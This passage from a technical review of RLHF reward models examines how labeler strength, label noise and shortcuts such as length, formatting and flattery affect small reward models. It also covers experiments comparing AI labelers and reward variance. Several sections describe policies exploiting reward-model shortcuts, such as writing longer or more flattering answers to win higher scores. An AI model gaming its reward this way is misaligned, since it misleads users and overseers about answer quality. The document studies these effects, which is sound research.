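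Accuracy on fixed pairs therefore does not show much of the damage from swapped labels. Wu also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the chosen answers with a model trained on the unswapped labels. The benefit of choosing the best answer this way shrank as the noise increased and was zero at 50%, even though the noisy model's own scores kept rising.

Real labelers make most of their mistakes on hard pairs, where errors do more harm. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the 30% with the largest gaps. This favours stronger labelers but exaggerates their benefit, because a weak labeler that guessed on hard pairs would still get about half of them right.

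One of Wu's results doesn't fit the calculation. Random swaps weaken every feature's link to the labels in the same proportion, so the reward model shouldn't rely on length any more than before. But the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.22 at 10% and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it was 0.15, though a measure based only on the order of the scores gave 0.39. The labels at 50% contained no information about length, so the preference for long answers must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the pretrained network. A small reward model seems to rely on length when the labels provide little information.

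### When a more accurate labeler does harm

A preference label is learnable if the reward model could predict it from features it can compute. Even a correct label may not be learnable, for example when the only difference between two answers is a date that the reward model can't recognise as wrong. The model may then learn to predict the label from some other feature that happens to fit.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answer pairs, 60 have one answer with a visible fault that both labelers and the reward model can detect. The other 40 have one answer with a subtle error that the reward model can't detect. On those 40, the strong labeler always picks the right answer, while the weak labeler guesses. The right answer happens to be the longer one in 30 of the 40.

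The strong labeler's student can't detect the reasons behind the labels on the 40 subtle pairs, but it can detect length, and the longer answer wins 30 of them. The loss on these pairs is lowest if the student scores the longer answer higher by $\log(30/10)$, or 1.10. On a similar set of pairs, this student gets the 60 visible cases and 30 of the subtle ones right, for a total of 90 out of 100. The weak labeler's guesses on the subtle pairs are unrelated to length, so its student gets about half of those right, for a total of about 80.

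Once policy training begins, the policy learns to write longer answers, even when they are wrong, because the strong labeler's student rewards length. If the right answer is now the longer one in only 10 of the 40 subtle pairs, the strong labeler's student scores 70 and the weak labeler's still scores 80. The table includes two variations.

| Labeler | Correct labels | Student's score on similar pairs | Student's score after policy training |
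|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Weak, guesses | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Strong, no link between length and correctness | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Weak, always prefers the longer answer | 90 | 90 | 70 |

If the right answer is longer in exactly half of the subtle pairs, the student has no length shortcut to learn and the harm disappears. A weak labeler that favours longer answers does no better than the strong one. Its student may even rely on length more heavily, because the labeler prefers the longer answer in all 40 subtle pairs, and the loss keeps falling as the student widens the reward gap between the longer and shorter answers.

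For the stronger labeler to produce the worse reward model in this way, four things have to be true:

1. Some correct labels depend on something that the reward model can't detect.
2. On those pairs, the right answer tends to have a feature that the reward model can detect.
3. In the answers that the policy writes later, that tendency reverses.
4. The weaker labeler's student doesn't rely on the same feature.

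The third condition is hard to meet, because both students would score 80 if the link to length only disappeared, with the right answer longer in 20 of the 40 pairs. The fourth may also be hard to meet, because Wu's reward models relied more on length when their labels were noisier.

In the example, the strong labeler's student wins by 90 to 80 on pairs like those in training. An experiment that uses a series of labelers to test for a capacity gap would therefore miss the harm if its test pairs came from the same source as its training pairs. It should also test the reward models on answers from a policy trained on their scores.

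### Length and other shortcuts

Length predicts many preference labels. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) measured how often a rule that picks the longer answer agrees with the label, leaving out pairs of similar length. The rule agreed 52% of the time on HH-RLHF and 70% on MT-Bench, a smaller set labelled mainly by graduate students. On UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, it agreed 57% of the time in one version and 67% in another.

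The data company Argilla found inconsistencies in GPT-4's overall scores in UltraFeedback, so it made a second version by averaging GPT-4's ratings for separate qualities, such as truthfulness. Wu notes that the corrected ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. If the corrected labels are more accurate, then better labels had a stronger link to length here, as in the example. But the two versions don't contain exactly the same pairs, which could explain part of the difference.

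Hauptvogel and colleagues also used such rules to produce training labels. They combined simple features, including length, vocabulary and how many numbers an answer contains, and labelled new pairs without checking whether any answer was correct. For the question of when Nebraska joined the United States, the combined rules ranked "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867". Adding 16,522 pairs labelled by such rules to 989 real ones from MT-Bench still raised a small reward model's score on unseen MT-Bench pairs from 71.2% to 78.2%. The results were noisy, with only 386 examples in the test set. On HH-RLHF, the method helped only when real labels were scarce. Still, a reward model can score higher on a test by learning shortcuts that also predict the test's labels.

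Wang, Lin and colleagues observed this kind of learning in reward models trained on votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Early in training, a reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and on 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second slowly improved. The models' choices followed length more closely than the votes did, but this difference shrank with more data and with larger models.

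In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested four more features: list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared the choices of four reward models with those of people. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. On the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

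They trace some of this to the training data. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time, but the reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. The models may not have exaggerated the pattern, because a reward model that had learned the 65.5% exactly would give the list a small advantage, which would decide every pair whose answers were otherwise equal. The same effect could explain part of Wang, Lin and colleagues' finding about length. Whether the models exaggerated the pattern hardly matters for a policy in training, since it can gain the advantage every time.

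Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the frontier models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A stronger labeler can therefore pass its own shortcut, such as favoring flattery, on to the reward model, even when flattering answers are no more likely to be correct.

Developers can weaken a shortcut by adding pairs that contradict it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the overall score on RewardBench did not drop. In the 100-pair example, adding 20 pairs in which the longer answer loses would cancel the link to length, because longer answers would then win 30 of 60.

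Another option is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reports that training on ties reduces reliance on irrelevant features in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the example, adding 40 ties would leave longer answers with 50 wins out of 80 and reduce the best gap from 1.10 to 0.51. The reward model would still rank the subtle pairs by length, but the policy would gain less from padding its answers.

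Removing length from the data altogether discards useful information, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which two ways of reducing the link between length and score also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. Recent reward models still have this link. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.37 between length and score in an 8-billion-parameter model from the research institute AllenAI.

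### Judgements that small reward models fail to learn

Skywork-Reward-V2 shows which judgements depend most on the reward model's size, because every size learned from the same 26 million pairs. The table shows four models built on Qwen3. The easy and hard pairs come from RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts a reward model from content. The answer with the more elaborate style is the better one in easy pairs and the worse one in hard pairs. The other columns come from RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four answers on most questions.

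| Parameters | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.3 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 84.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 93.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 | 72.7 | 89.1 |
| 4 billion | 92.1 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 73.2 | 92.2 |
| 8 billion | 91.9 | 70.1 | 79.8 | 77.0 | 94.0 |

The smallest model does about as well as the largest when style points to the right answer, but barely better than chance when style points to the wrong one. It also trails the largest by more than 20 points on factuality, probably because it has only 0.6 billion parameters and knows fewer facts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists factuality, mathematics and following precise instructions as the weakest areas for even the best reward models.

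The base model and the quality of the training data matter as well as size. An 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scored 86.5 on hard pairs, compared with 70.1 for the Qwen3 model of the same size trained on the same pairs. A 27-billion-parameter model from the earlier Skywork series scored only 42.1 on hard pairs, worse than guessing. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on the older Skywork data scored almost the same on hard pairs, at 42.4, despite scoring 87.6 on easy ones. The new 0.6-billion-parameter model beats both on hard pairs, so better data can make even a very small reward model less dependent on style.

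Wang, Lin and colleagues tested their reward models on six sets of questions with checkable answers, covering code, mathematics, knowledge and precise instructions. More training pairs didn't help the 1.5-billion-parameter model on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on harder sets, including graduate-level science questions, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. Every size got better at rejecting answers that were off-topic or contained planted errors. Small reward models can therefore learn something about correctness, but apparently not enough to check difficult answers.

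Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that unlearnable labels do harm in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained models with DPO on half of a dataset, measured the loss on each pair in the other half, and repeated this to rank all the pairs by difficulty. Then they trained new models with and without the hardest pairs. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the hardest pairs lowered the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by 9.4%.

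To test whether wrong labels caused the drop in performance, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped. They also found that larger models could use more of the data. The best share was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's difficulty ranking than with its own, which suggests that difficulty depends partly on the model being trained.

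Reversing the labels rules out that most of them were wrong, but many could still have been nearly random, which reversing wouldn't fix. The evaluator was also a reward model, and the method tended to produce longer answers. DPO trains the model that writes the answers, and Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to methods with a separate reward model. The experiment supports the idea that hard labels can harm a small student, but it didn't vary the labeler's strength, so it doesn't show that stronger labelers produce more hard labels.

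### Labels based on reasoning that the student never sees

Many frontier labelers now write long chains of reasoning before they choose an answer. A reward model trained on the choices gets none of that reasoning and has to score answers without any reasoning of its own.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their labeler was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, set to its highest reasoning effort. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the labeler's verdicts alone, and another on both the verdicts and the labeler's written reasoning, which also reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. Both copies output a verdict in words instead of a score, but the one trained on verdicts alone is otherwise close to a reward model.

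| Student | Agreement with labeler before training | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 79.8% | 90.0% |
| Written reasoning | 85.0% | 94.8% |

Training on verdicts alone halved the student's disagreements with the labeler, from about 20% of pairs to 10%, so most labels could be predicted without the reasoning behind them. The reasoning student disagreed on about half as many pairs as the verdict-only student. The labels that only the reasoning student matched are good candidates for labels that are correct but that a reward model returning only a score can't learn, although the study measured agreement with the labeler, not whether the labeler was right.

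Part of the advantage comes from the student's own reasoning and part from having seen the labeler's. Liu, Yu and colleagues separated these effects in a task that involved rating single answers from 0 to 9. They trained some reasoning students only by rewarding ratings close to the labeler's, without showing them its reasoning. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 86.0 when trained without the labeler's reasoning and 89.3 when trained with it. The 4-billion-parameter student gained less, from 85.1 to 85.9.

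The verdict-only judges had high agreement on fixed examples, but every policy trained on their ratings eventually got worse according to gpt-oss-120b, even as most received the highest possible rating from the judge itself. Larger judges only delayed the decline. The 100-pair example depends on this kind of shift, though the study doesn't show that a weaker labeler would have produced a better judge.

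Labels based on evidence the reward model doesn't see can also help it a great deal. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared three ways for human annotators to label pairs for a reward model that averaged 71.0 over several benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants and had code run to check it. Each method used different pairs, but reward models trained on the three sets before this labeling differed by at most 0.6 points.

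The reward model gained most from the labels that depended on search results or code output, even though it never saw either. One likely reason is that it had already learned many of the relevant facts in pretraining. Labels that consistently favour true answers train it to give those facts more weight in its score, including facts that no annotator checked. A smaller reward model retains fewer facts from pretraining, so it would be able to learn from fewer of the same labels.

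## Experiments that compare AI labelers

In theory, a stronger labeler could produce either a better or a worse small reward model. Only experiments that train reward models on labels from different labelers can show which happens.

### The experiment that would settle it

The basic test keeps the prompts, the answers and the small reward model fixed and varies only the strength of the labeler. For a decisive result, the labelers should come from one model family, such as five sizes of the same model, because models from different developers differ in their preferences as well as their strength. Researchers would train the reward model several times on each set of labels, with different random seeds, and test every copy on pairs with trusted labels that none of the labelers produced. Some test pairs should resemble the training pairs, and others should come from policies trained on the reward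 models, because in the 100-pair example the harm appeared only on pairs of that second kind.

If the reward model's accuracy levelled off as the labels improved, paying for the strongest labeler would waste money but wouldn't make the reward model worse. If accuracy fell, that would be a capacity gap, and repeating the series with a larger reward model would help to identify the cause. If the small model's limits caused the fall, the larger model should do best with a stronger labeler than the small model did, as in the distillation experiments.

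Another control would separate the effect of the number of mistakes from the effect of the kind of mistakes. The researchers would randomly reverse some of the strongest labeler's labels until they were only as accurate as a weaker labeler's. If the weaker labeler's labels still produced a better reward model, then it matters which pairs a labeler gets wrong.

The test set would have to be large, because many of the drops in the distillation experiments were smaller than one percentage point. Suppose one reward model is right and the other wrong on 15% of the test pairs. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 0.9 points, so a one-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 20,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.3 points.

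None of the studies covered here ran this whole series. Lee and colleagues came closest, training reward models on labels from two sizes of Google's PaLM 2.

### Two sizes of PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues had three sizes of PaLM 2 compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and checked the labels against human choices. They then trained two PaLM 2 Extra-Small reward models, one on labels from the smallest labeler and one on labels from the largest, and used each to train a policy. The last two columns show how often people preferred the policy's summaries to those the same model wrote before reinforcement learning. The final column adjusts for length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries.

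| Labeler | Labels that match human choices | Reward model's accuracy | Policy preferred | Policy preferred, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | not trained | not trained | not trained |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 74.2% | 71% | 59% |
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% | 61% |

The larger labeler produced a reward model that was 7.8 points more accurate, the opposite of what a capacity gap would produce. The policies did not clearly benefit, because the difference between 68% and 71% is not statistically significant and disappears after adjusting for length.

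The labels differed in accuracy by 15.3 points, about twice as much as the reward models. The two gaps may not be strictly comparable, because the researchers checked the summary labels only on pairs where the human annotators had been confident. Still, there is good reason to expect a reward model trained on the weak labeler's choices to do better than those labels suggest. PaLM 2 Extra-Small often chose by position. In 56% of pairs it picked the same position again after the researchers swapped the two summaries, compared with 18% for PaLM 2 Large. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't learn this habit. Some of a weak labeler's other mistakes can't be learned either, which also helps the reward model.

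An experiment with two labelers can't show reward model quality rising and then falling as labelers get stronger. The smaller labeler was also the same size as the reward model, so only one labeler was clearly stronger than its student. If Lee and colleagues had trained a reward model on PaLM 2 Small's labels and it had scored above 74.2%, that would have been a capacity gap. The largest labeler dates from 2023 and is far weaker than today's frontier models, so the experiment provides little evidence about labelers as strong as current ones.

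In one case in the same paper, better labels produced a less accurate reward model. PaLM 2 Large labelled the pairs twice, once with a short prompt to choose the better summary and once with detailed criteria and an instruction to reason in writing first. The second prompt raised the labels' agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 74.2%.

The labeler was the same model both times, so its size can't explain the drop in the reward model's accuracy. Written reasoning may have made the soft labels too extreme, as Bai and colleagues had found in the Constitutional AI experiments. It may also have produced labels that were harder to predict for a small model that does no reasoning of its own. Lee and colleagues didn't test either explanation. The drop in accuracy didn't visibly harm the resulting policy. People preferred the summaries from the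 policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length.

Reward model accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy quality in harmless dialogue. The reward model trained on human labels was 72.1% accurate, compared with 69.7% for the one trained on AI labels. But people rated 88% of answers from the policy trained with AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained with human labels. The accuracy comparison may unfairly favour the reward model trained on human labels, because the same kind of annotators labelled the test pairs.

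### Two judges of similar strength

Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model, Qwen2.5-3B, on labels from each of two AI models from different developers. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 10,000 prompts, and either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B chose the better of two answers to each. As judges on RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 82.4 and Qwen3-14B scored 83.9. The reward models trained on their labels in the ordinary way scored 70.3 and 71.8, respectively.

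The labeler that was 1.5 points better as a judge also produced the better reward model, by the same margin. The two labelers are too close in strength to show a capacity gap or rule one out. GPT-4o is the more famous model, but it was the weaker judge here, so its student's lower score is not evidence that stronger teachers produce worse reward models.

With only 1,000 prompts, the student of Qwen3-14B scored 64.6 and the student of GPT-4o scored 50.3, which is about chance. The judges' own scores differed by 1.5 points, which can hardly explain a 14-point gap between their students. GPT-4o's labels may have been harder to learn from few examples, or its student's low score could be bad luck in one training run, since the comparison gives a single score for each labeler.

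Both students had learned to rely on style. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style, GPT-4o scored 48.2 as a judge and its student scored 13.6. Qwen3-14B scored 52.1 and its student scored 19.8. Before training, the small model had scored 34.3 on these pairs when the researchers prompted it as a judge, so training on the labels made it more dependent on style. On the easy pairs, both students beat their labelers. One would expect this if answers with more elaborate formatting usually won in the training data and the students learned to favor that formatting.

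The choice of labeler changed scores on the hard pairs by about 6 points, much less than the choice of training data did. The same small model scored 43.2 when it learned from answer pairs that already had trusted labels.

### Labels from short programs

*Codifying the Judge* compares GPT-4 with a much simpler labeler built from short Python programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 of these programs, which score an answer by features such as its coherence and structure. The researchers used 500 labelled pairs to select the most accurate programs, set a threshold below which each one abstains, and learn how to combine their votes. The programs then relabelled 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, that already had GPT-4 labels. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

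| Training data | Labeler | Accuracy on the same dataset | RewardBench score | Cost of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 97.2% | 52.2 | $364 |
| Prometheus | Programs | 92.2% | 55.8 | $7 |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 90.2% | 57.5 | $296 |
| JudgeLM | Programs | 82.8% | 61.6 | $6 |

On unseen pairs from their own dataset, reward models trained on GPT-4's labels did better than those trained on the programs' labels. That test probably favours the GPT-4-trained models, because its labels also seem to come from GPT-4. On RewardBench, the models trained on the programs' labels did better by about 4 points.

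A more likely explanation for this result than a capacity gap is that the reward model learned something about GPT-4's choices in the Prometheus dataset that doesn't hold elsewhere. The reward model predicted 97% of GPT-4's labels correctly on new pairs from that dataset, so very few of the labels were too hard for it to learn. Unlearnable labels would otherwise be a plausible cause, because a short program can use only fairly shallow features of a text, and a small reward model can probably compute most of them.

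The comparison also changes several things at once. Claude Opus 4.6 is a much newer model than GPT-4, so the programs may contain better judgement than the word "simple" suggests, and they were calibrated on 500 labelled pairs. All four reward models were weak, scoring between 52 and 62 on a test where guessing gives about 50. The advantage also wasn't uniform. On RewardBench's tricky chat questions, the Prometheus student of the programs scored 30.0 and the student of GPT-4 scored 38.8.

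### Human labels and Gemini labels

Labels from a strong AI can also produce a worse reward model than human labels do. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) started with 155,577 human choices between chatbot answers from Arena, a website where users compare models. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label the same pairs, and its labels matched the human ones 68% of the time. They then trained reward models with half a billion parameters on 45,000 human labels, 110,000 Gemini labels, or both.

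With ordinary training, the human labels alone gave the lowest loss on the test pairs, and the mixture fell in between. The Gemini labels alone gave the highest loss, even though they came from a far larger model and there were more than twice as many of them as human labels.

This isn't evidence of a capacity gap, because there was only one AI labeler and it's unknown whether a weaker one would have done better. Human labelers can't stand in for a weaker Gemini, since people may want different things from a chatbot. Human carelessness probably also caused many of the disagreements, which occurred on 32% of pairs.

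Measuring loss instead of accuracy may also exaggerate the difference. Suppose people choose the better answer 70% of the time. A reward model that gives this answer a 70% chance has an average loss of 0.61. A reward model trained on a more consistent labeler might score the two answers further apart and give the better one a 95% chance. Its average loss on the human choices is then 0.93, although both reward models rank the answers in the same order. Gemini's student could have been overconfident in this way.

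### Comparisons without a reward model

Other groups have compared labelers by training policies directly on each one's labels with DPO. A policy has to learn to write good answers, which is harder than learning to score them, so these results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) compares the widest range of labelers. Tao and Li trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter policy separately on labels from each of four models: OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4. A separate reward model then scored the policies' answers. The three smaller labelers gave nearly equal results, and OPT-125M's labels produced a better policy than GPT-4's.

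GPT-4 was the strongest labeler but did not produce the best results. The comparison was uneven, because Tao and Li had first trained the three smaller labelers on human labels from the same dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, while GPT-4 had only written instructions. Their result shows that a small model trained on one group of annotators' labels can predict that group's preferences better than a large general-purpose model. Among the three trained labelers, where the comparison is fairer, using a stronger one made little difference.

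OPT-125M's labels matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, but a policy trained on them scored 4.84, compared with 4.63 for a policy trained on the human labels. Over five different splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference could easily be chance, but it is still surprising that so many apparent errors did so little damage.

Tao and Li then ran a version of the control described above, reversing human labels at random until only 60.6% were unchanged, matching OPT-125M's rate of agreement with the human labels. The policy trained on these labels scored 3.91, nearly a point lower. OPT-125M's labels had mostly differed from the human ones on answers of similar quality, and the scoring model rated OPT-125M's choice higher in 44% of those cases, while the random reversals also affected pairs where one answer was clearly better.

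Wu found that wrong labels on close pairs do the most harm, which seems to conflict with this result. But Wu reversed all of those labels, while OPT-125M agreed with people on many close pairs. Many of its "errors" may also have been better choices than the annotators'. Either way, knowing how often a labeler agrees with people is not enough to predict what a student will learn from its labels.

A strong labeler can look more useful than it is if the policy starts from poor examples. In 2024 a common recipe was to fine-tune a model on answers written by GPT-3.5 and then train it on GPT-4's preferences. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, found that the second step raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points for most of the models they tried. But models fine-tuned only on answers written by GPT-4 did as well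 as those trained with the two-step recipe, or better. Adding GPT-4's preferences after this fine-tuning made no significant difference.

Much of the apparent benefit of the preferences therefore came from the difference in strength between the model that wrote the examples and the model that judged the answers. GPT-4 also judged the final results and might favour answers that resemble its own, but the same pattern appeared when Claude did both the labelling and the judging. Anyone comparing two labelers by the policies they produce should start both policies from the same model, and expect a smaller difference if that model has already learned from good examples.

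### Getting more out of a labeler

Several of these studies also tested ways to improve the labels or how a student learns from them. The resulting gains were often larger than the differences between labelers.

The easiest change to make is to the labeler's instructions. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, asking for written reasoning raised agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, and adding detailed criteria raised it to 78.0%. Some popular techniques lowered agreement. Including eight worked examples in the prompt reduced it to 69.8%, and averaging the verdicts from 16 separately sampled pieces of reasoning reduced it to between 72.8% and 76.2%. However, the detailed prompt shows that higher agreement need not mean a more accurate reward model.

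Zhou and colleagues asked the labeler for more than a choice, with three additions to ordinary training:

- **Score margins.** The labeler rates both answers, and the reward model learns to reproduce the difference. If the ratings are 8 and 5, the loss is lowest when the reward model's scores are 3 points apart.
- **Refined pairs.** The labeler rewrites the losing answer with as few changes as possible, so that the new version is better. One losing answer recommended `L[0]` to get the last element of a list in Python, and the rewritten version differed only in recommending `L[-1]`. Length and style can't predict the label in such a pair.
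- **Text training.** While it learns to score answers, the reward model also keeps practising to predict text written by the labeler. This is meant to preserve the knowledge of language it gained in pretraining.

The table shows RewardBench scores as the researchers added each part in turn.

| Training | GPT-4o as labeler | Qwen3-14B as labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, choices only | 70.3 | 71.8 |
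| With score margins | 72.7 | 75.7 |
| With refined pairs as well | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| With text training as well | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| The labeler itself as judge | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The full method added 8 to 9 points and brought both students within 4 points of their labelers. It helped even more with 1,000 prompts, where the students scored 76.1 and 76.4, nearly eliminating the unexpected 14-point difference between the two labelers' students. The problem seems to have been that a bare choice conveys too little information. If GPT-4o's labels had been beyond the student's capacity, extra information from the same labeler should not have closed the difference so completely.

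The students still relied on style after the method was applied. They scored 32.2 and 34.6 on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, far better than before but only about the same as the small model before any training.

Another approach is to give some labels more influence than others. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) followed Tao and Li's design in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, using OPT-125M and a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as labelers. Each labeler was a small reward model trained on human labels, so the difference $\Delta$ between its scores for two responses shows how confident it is. Policies trained on only the most confident 30% of a labeler's labels did better than policies trained on all the human labels.

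Afzali and colleagues then kept every pair but multiplied its loss by a weight:

$$C = 2\,\sigma(\Delta) - 1$$

A score difference of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10. With this weighting, a labeler trained on 20% of the human labels produced a better policy than the full set of human labels did.

Labels that a model with 125 million parameters can predict confidently are almost by definition learnable for a small student, so the result fits the idea of learnable labels. It also agrees with Gao, Li and colleagues' finding that dropping the hardest pairs helps. But it doesn't establish either for reward models, because the students were policies larger than their labelers, each result comes from a single run, and a reward model judged the answers. A filter like this may also remove the pairs that would teach a reward model to check facts.

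Driss and colleagues learned a weight for each training pair instead of taking it from the labeler. They trained a reward model, measured its loss on a small set of trusted pairs, and calculated how that loss would change if each training pair counted slightly more or less. They adjusted the weights accordingly and repeated the process. With learned weights, the reward model trained on Gemini's labels came much closer to the one trained on human labels, and training on a mixture of both gave the best reward model.

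Simply pooling human and AI labels did not help in the same study or in Lee and colleagues' work. Their policy trained on pooled labels beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The weights seem to make the mixture useful. Learning them requires a few thousand trusted pairs, which a developer could instead use directly for training. Driss and colleagues tested that alternative on a set of science, mathematics and coding questions. For every number of trusted pairs they tried, it worked best to use 250 to learn the weights and train on the rest. Weights learned with the half-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the computationally demanding step of learning them has to run only once, on a small model.

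*Codifying the Judge* tested a combination of labelers in which programs labeled the pairs where their votes were clear and passed the uncertain pairs to a language model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the combination was 5 percentage points more accurate than the model alone and nearly three times as fast. With small language models, accuracy was usually highest when the programs passed on between 32% and 42% of the pairs. The study tested the combination as a judge and did not train a reward model on its labels.

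Human checking can improve labels further, as it did in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, but that result doesn't show how AI labelers would rank against each other.

### Choosing a labeler

None of these experiments shows a reward model getting worse because its labeler got stronger. The only comparison of AI labelers within one family, on the same pairs and with the same reward model, favoured the larger labeler. Every result that looks like a capacity gap has another explanation at least as good, such as a labeler trained for the task or a newer model behind the programs. But the evidence against a gap is also limited, because no study trained the same small reward model on labels from three or more sizes of one labeler.

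The experiments give good reason not to choose a labeler by its own score. Judges whose scores differed by 1.5 points produced students whose scores differed by 14, and two sets of labels with the same 60.6% agreement with people produced very different policies. A developer can instead run a small version of the missing experiment, in which each candidate labeler labels the same few thousand pairs. The developer then trains the intended reward model on each set of labels and tests each resulting model on trusted pairs.

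Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than one cent, so 5,000 labels from one candidate labeler would cost under $50. The 2,000 human labels for the test set would cost at least $2,000, but the developer can reuse the test set whenever a new labeler comes out.

A pilot that is too small could pick the wrong labeler. The gap between GPT-4o's and Qwen3-14B's students shrank from 14 points at 1,000 prompts to 1.5 points at 10,000, so it is worth running the pilot at two sizes to see whether the ranking holds. The best two or three candidates should then each train a policy from the same starting model, with people or a model that is not one of the candidates judging the answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a developer who skipped this last step would have chosen the short prompt, which produced a more accurate reward model but summaries that people liked less.

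## Teachers that score the student's own answers

After labeling, the reward model becomes the policy's teacher. Its accuracy depends only on the order in which it ranks answers, so an accurate reward model can still teach the policy slowly if its scores are too close together.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation with the reward variance. If the policy gives answer $j$ with probability $p_j$ and the reward model scores it $r_j$, the variance for that prompt is

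$$V = \sum_j p_j\,(r_j - \bar{r})^2$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average score. Answers that the policy almost never writes have a $p_j$ near zero and barely count, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, listed from best to worst in true quality. The policy writes B and C half the time each and almost never writes A. The table compares two reward models.

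| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Flawed model | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The accurate model makes no mistakes, but nearly all of its separation is between A and the rest, and the policy doesn't write A. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own logit, and training changes that logit at the rate

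$$p_j\,(r_j - \bar{r})$$

For B, this is $0.5 \times 0.005 = 0.0025$ with the accurate model and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ with the flawed one. The policy therefore moves from C to B 100 times faster with the flawed model. Going from 50% B to 90% B takes about 6.6 units of training time with the flawed model and 664 with the accurate one.

The flawed model becomes a problem later in training because it scores B above A. Training settles on B, and if the policy began to write A, the scores would make A less likely again. Only the accurate model can lead the policy to A, though this may take a very long time. If the policy writes A once in a million answers, the push towards A is about 2,500 times weaker than the already tiny push towards B.

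For a policy that writes A and B half the time each, the accurate model's rewards have a variance of 0.24, and training on them quickly shifts the policy toward A. The flawed model's rewards have a variance of 0.06 and shift the policy toward B, which is worse. The accurate model is therefore the better teacher for this policy, although it was not for the previous one.

### Why low variance slows learning

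The formula for the rate of change contains the idea of the proof. The overall size of an update, for a policy with one logit per answer, is

$$\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2\,(r_j-\bar{r})^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_j p_j\,(r_j-\bar{r})^2} = \sqrt{V}$$

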